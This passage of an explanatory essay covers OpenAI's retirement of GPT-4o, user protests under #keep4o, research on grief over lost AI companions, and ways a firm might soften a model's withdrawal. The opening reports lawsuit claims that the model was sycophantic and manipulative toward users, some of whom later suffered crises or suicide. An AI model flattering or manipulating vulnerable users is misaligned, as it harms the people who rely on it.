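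Families who blamed GPT-4o saw its warmth as the danger. Seven lawsuits filed in November 2025 accuse OpenAI of releasing the model too early, despite internal warnings that it was sycophantic and manipulative, Fortune (2025) reported. By the time OpenAI retired the model, a California judge had decided to combine 13 cases, The Decoder reported. The cases involved users who had killed themselves, attempted suicide or had mental breakdowns, and at least one who had killed another person. The Human Line Project, a support group for victims, had collected about 300 cases of delusions linked to chatbots, most involving GPT-4o.

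Altman had said in October that some users loved GPT-4o and that it was causing others harm they didn't want. Neither group's accounts show how common its experience was. A person who credits the model with saving their life can't know what would have happened without it, and a lawsuit's claims remain unproven until a court accepts them. To learn whether the model did more harm than good, researchers would need to compare its users with similar people who used another model.

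Users protested for reasons beyond grief. Wu collected 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026 with the hashtag #keep4o. Among posts that gave a reason for keeping the model, 37% cited trust or a continuing relationship, 31% its style or the quality of its answers, and 28% the lack of an equivalent replacement. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) found signs of emotional attachment in 27% of 1,482 posts.

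By contrast, *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) draws on earlier attachment research to suggest that the protest can be read as grief rather than a rational judgment that the newer models were worse. But a person can miss a companion and also have good reasons to think the replacement is worse.

Wu's figures describe the movement, not GPT-4o users as a whole. The posts came from 6,270 accounts that used the hashtag, and another OpenAI model, GPT-4o mini, sorted them into categories. Wu had only partly checked the model's categorizations against a human coder's.

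### Reducing the harm of a withdrawal

The best experimental evidence supports letting users restore the old version. De Freitas and colleagues asked 320 users of AI companions to imagine an update. Among those told that their companion had turned cold and rejected them, expected mourning averaged 51 on a 100-point scale if they couldn't restore the old version and 39 if they could. Among those told that nothing had changed, it averaged 8 without the option and 16 with it, perhaps because the offer made them suspect a hidden change.

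Restoring the old version isn't a solution when that version is dangerous. The experiment also measured how people expected to feel about an imaginary update, and real grief may differ. Still, the experiment suggests that changes in how a companion treats its user are especially painful, so a firm might cause less distress by removing a dangerous behavior while keeping the companion's familiar manner. That is difficult if the companion's warmth is the problem, as critics of GPT-4o argued.

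False hope may make a loss harder to accept. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) is a close reading of about 800 Reddit posts about losing AI companions. Users who thought a change was reversible tended to keep trying to fix it, while those who saw it as final were more likely to reflect and move on. The evidence is not entirely consistent, because the paper's summary also lists repeated attempts at fixing as a common response to losses that users saw as permanent.

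This suggests that a firm should say plainly whether a feature will return. OpenAI was unclear about GPT-4o, though probably not on purpose. It removed the model, restored it after users protested, promised to keep it and then retired it. This gave users reason to think that another protest might work.

Advance notice gives people time to finish their work and prepare for the loss of a feature, but the feature can keep causing harm in the meantime. Suppose a feature contributes to four serious crises a month, and removing it without warning would cause ten among people who depend on it. If a month's notice reduces those ten to seven, the four crises during that month bring the total to eleven, one more than with immediate removal. If the firm also limits use during that month so that the feature contributes to only two crises, the total falls to nine.

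OpenAI gave no warning before removing GPT-4o in August 2025 and two weeks' notice before removing it again in 2026. More people posted under #keep4o around the second removal, but that removal was permanent and the two weeks gave opponents time to organize, so the increase doesn't mean that notice made things worse.

**Gradual limits** reduce use before the final date. Character.AI phased in its ban for teenagers this way. Poonsiriwong and colleagues report that several users still described the ban as "absolute hell," but their posts can't show whether an immediate cutoff would have been worse. A firm could also immediately stop accepting new users, so that fewer people become attached during the notice period.

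**Exporting data** lets people keep stories, work and personal memories after they lose the feature. Some users also feed old conversations into another chatbot to recreate a companion. One user in the Reddit study described doing this repeatedly, only for the companion to "glitch, and die again," and called the cycle an addiction. An export that helps one person finish a novel may therefore prolong another's grief. It can also move the danger to a service the first firm doesn't control.

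**Referral to help** matters most for people who used the feature in place of a friend or therapist. When Replika changed in 2023, volunteer moderators on Reddit posted links to suicide prevention services. In a help page published with its 2026 announcement of GPT-4o's retirement, OpenAI acknowledged that the change could upset people who had relied on the model in stressful times. Two weeks after the retirement, OpenAI said in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) that a trusted-contact feature for adults was coming soon. The feature would have been more useful to GPT-4o's users if it had been ready before the model was retired.

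Poonsiriwong and colleagues propose building the ending into an AI companion's design. One of their designs is a cloud-shaped companion with a fixed lifespan, so users know from the beginning that the relationship will end. Other designs encourage users to practice social skills with real people. The researchers offer these as illustrations for developers to adapt, not as proven treatments.

A firm could test all these measures when it next retires a model, by randomly giving some users two weeks' notice and others six, or by limiting use for only one group. Suppose the model had 300,000 remaining users, split into two equal groups, and 0.15% of them showed signs of suicidal planning or intent each week, the rate OpenAI estimated for all ChatGPT users. Each group would then include about 225 such people a week, and a 25% drop in one group would be unlikely to occur by chance. The firm would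 have to follow up with people who stopped using its service, because those most upset by the loss might be the first to leave.
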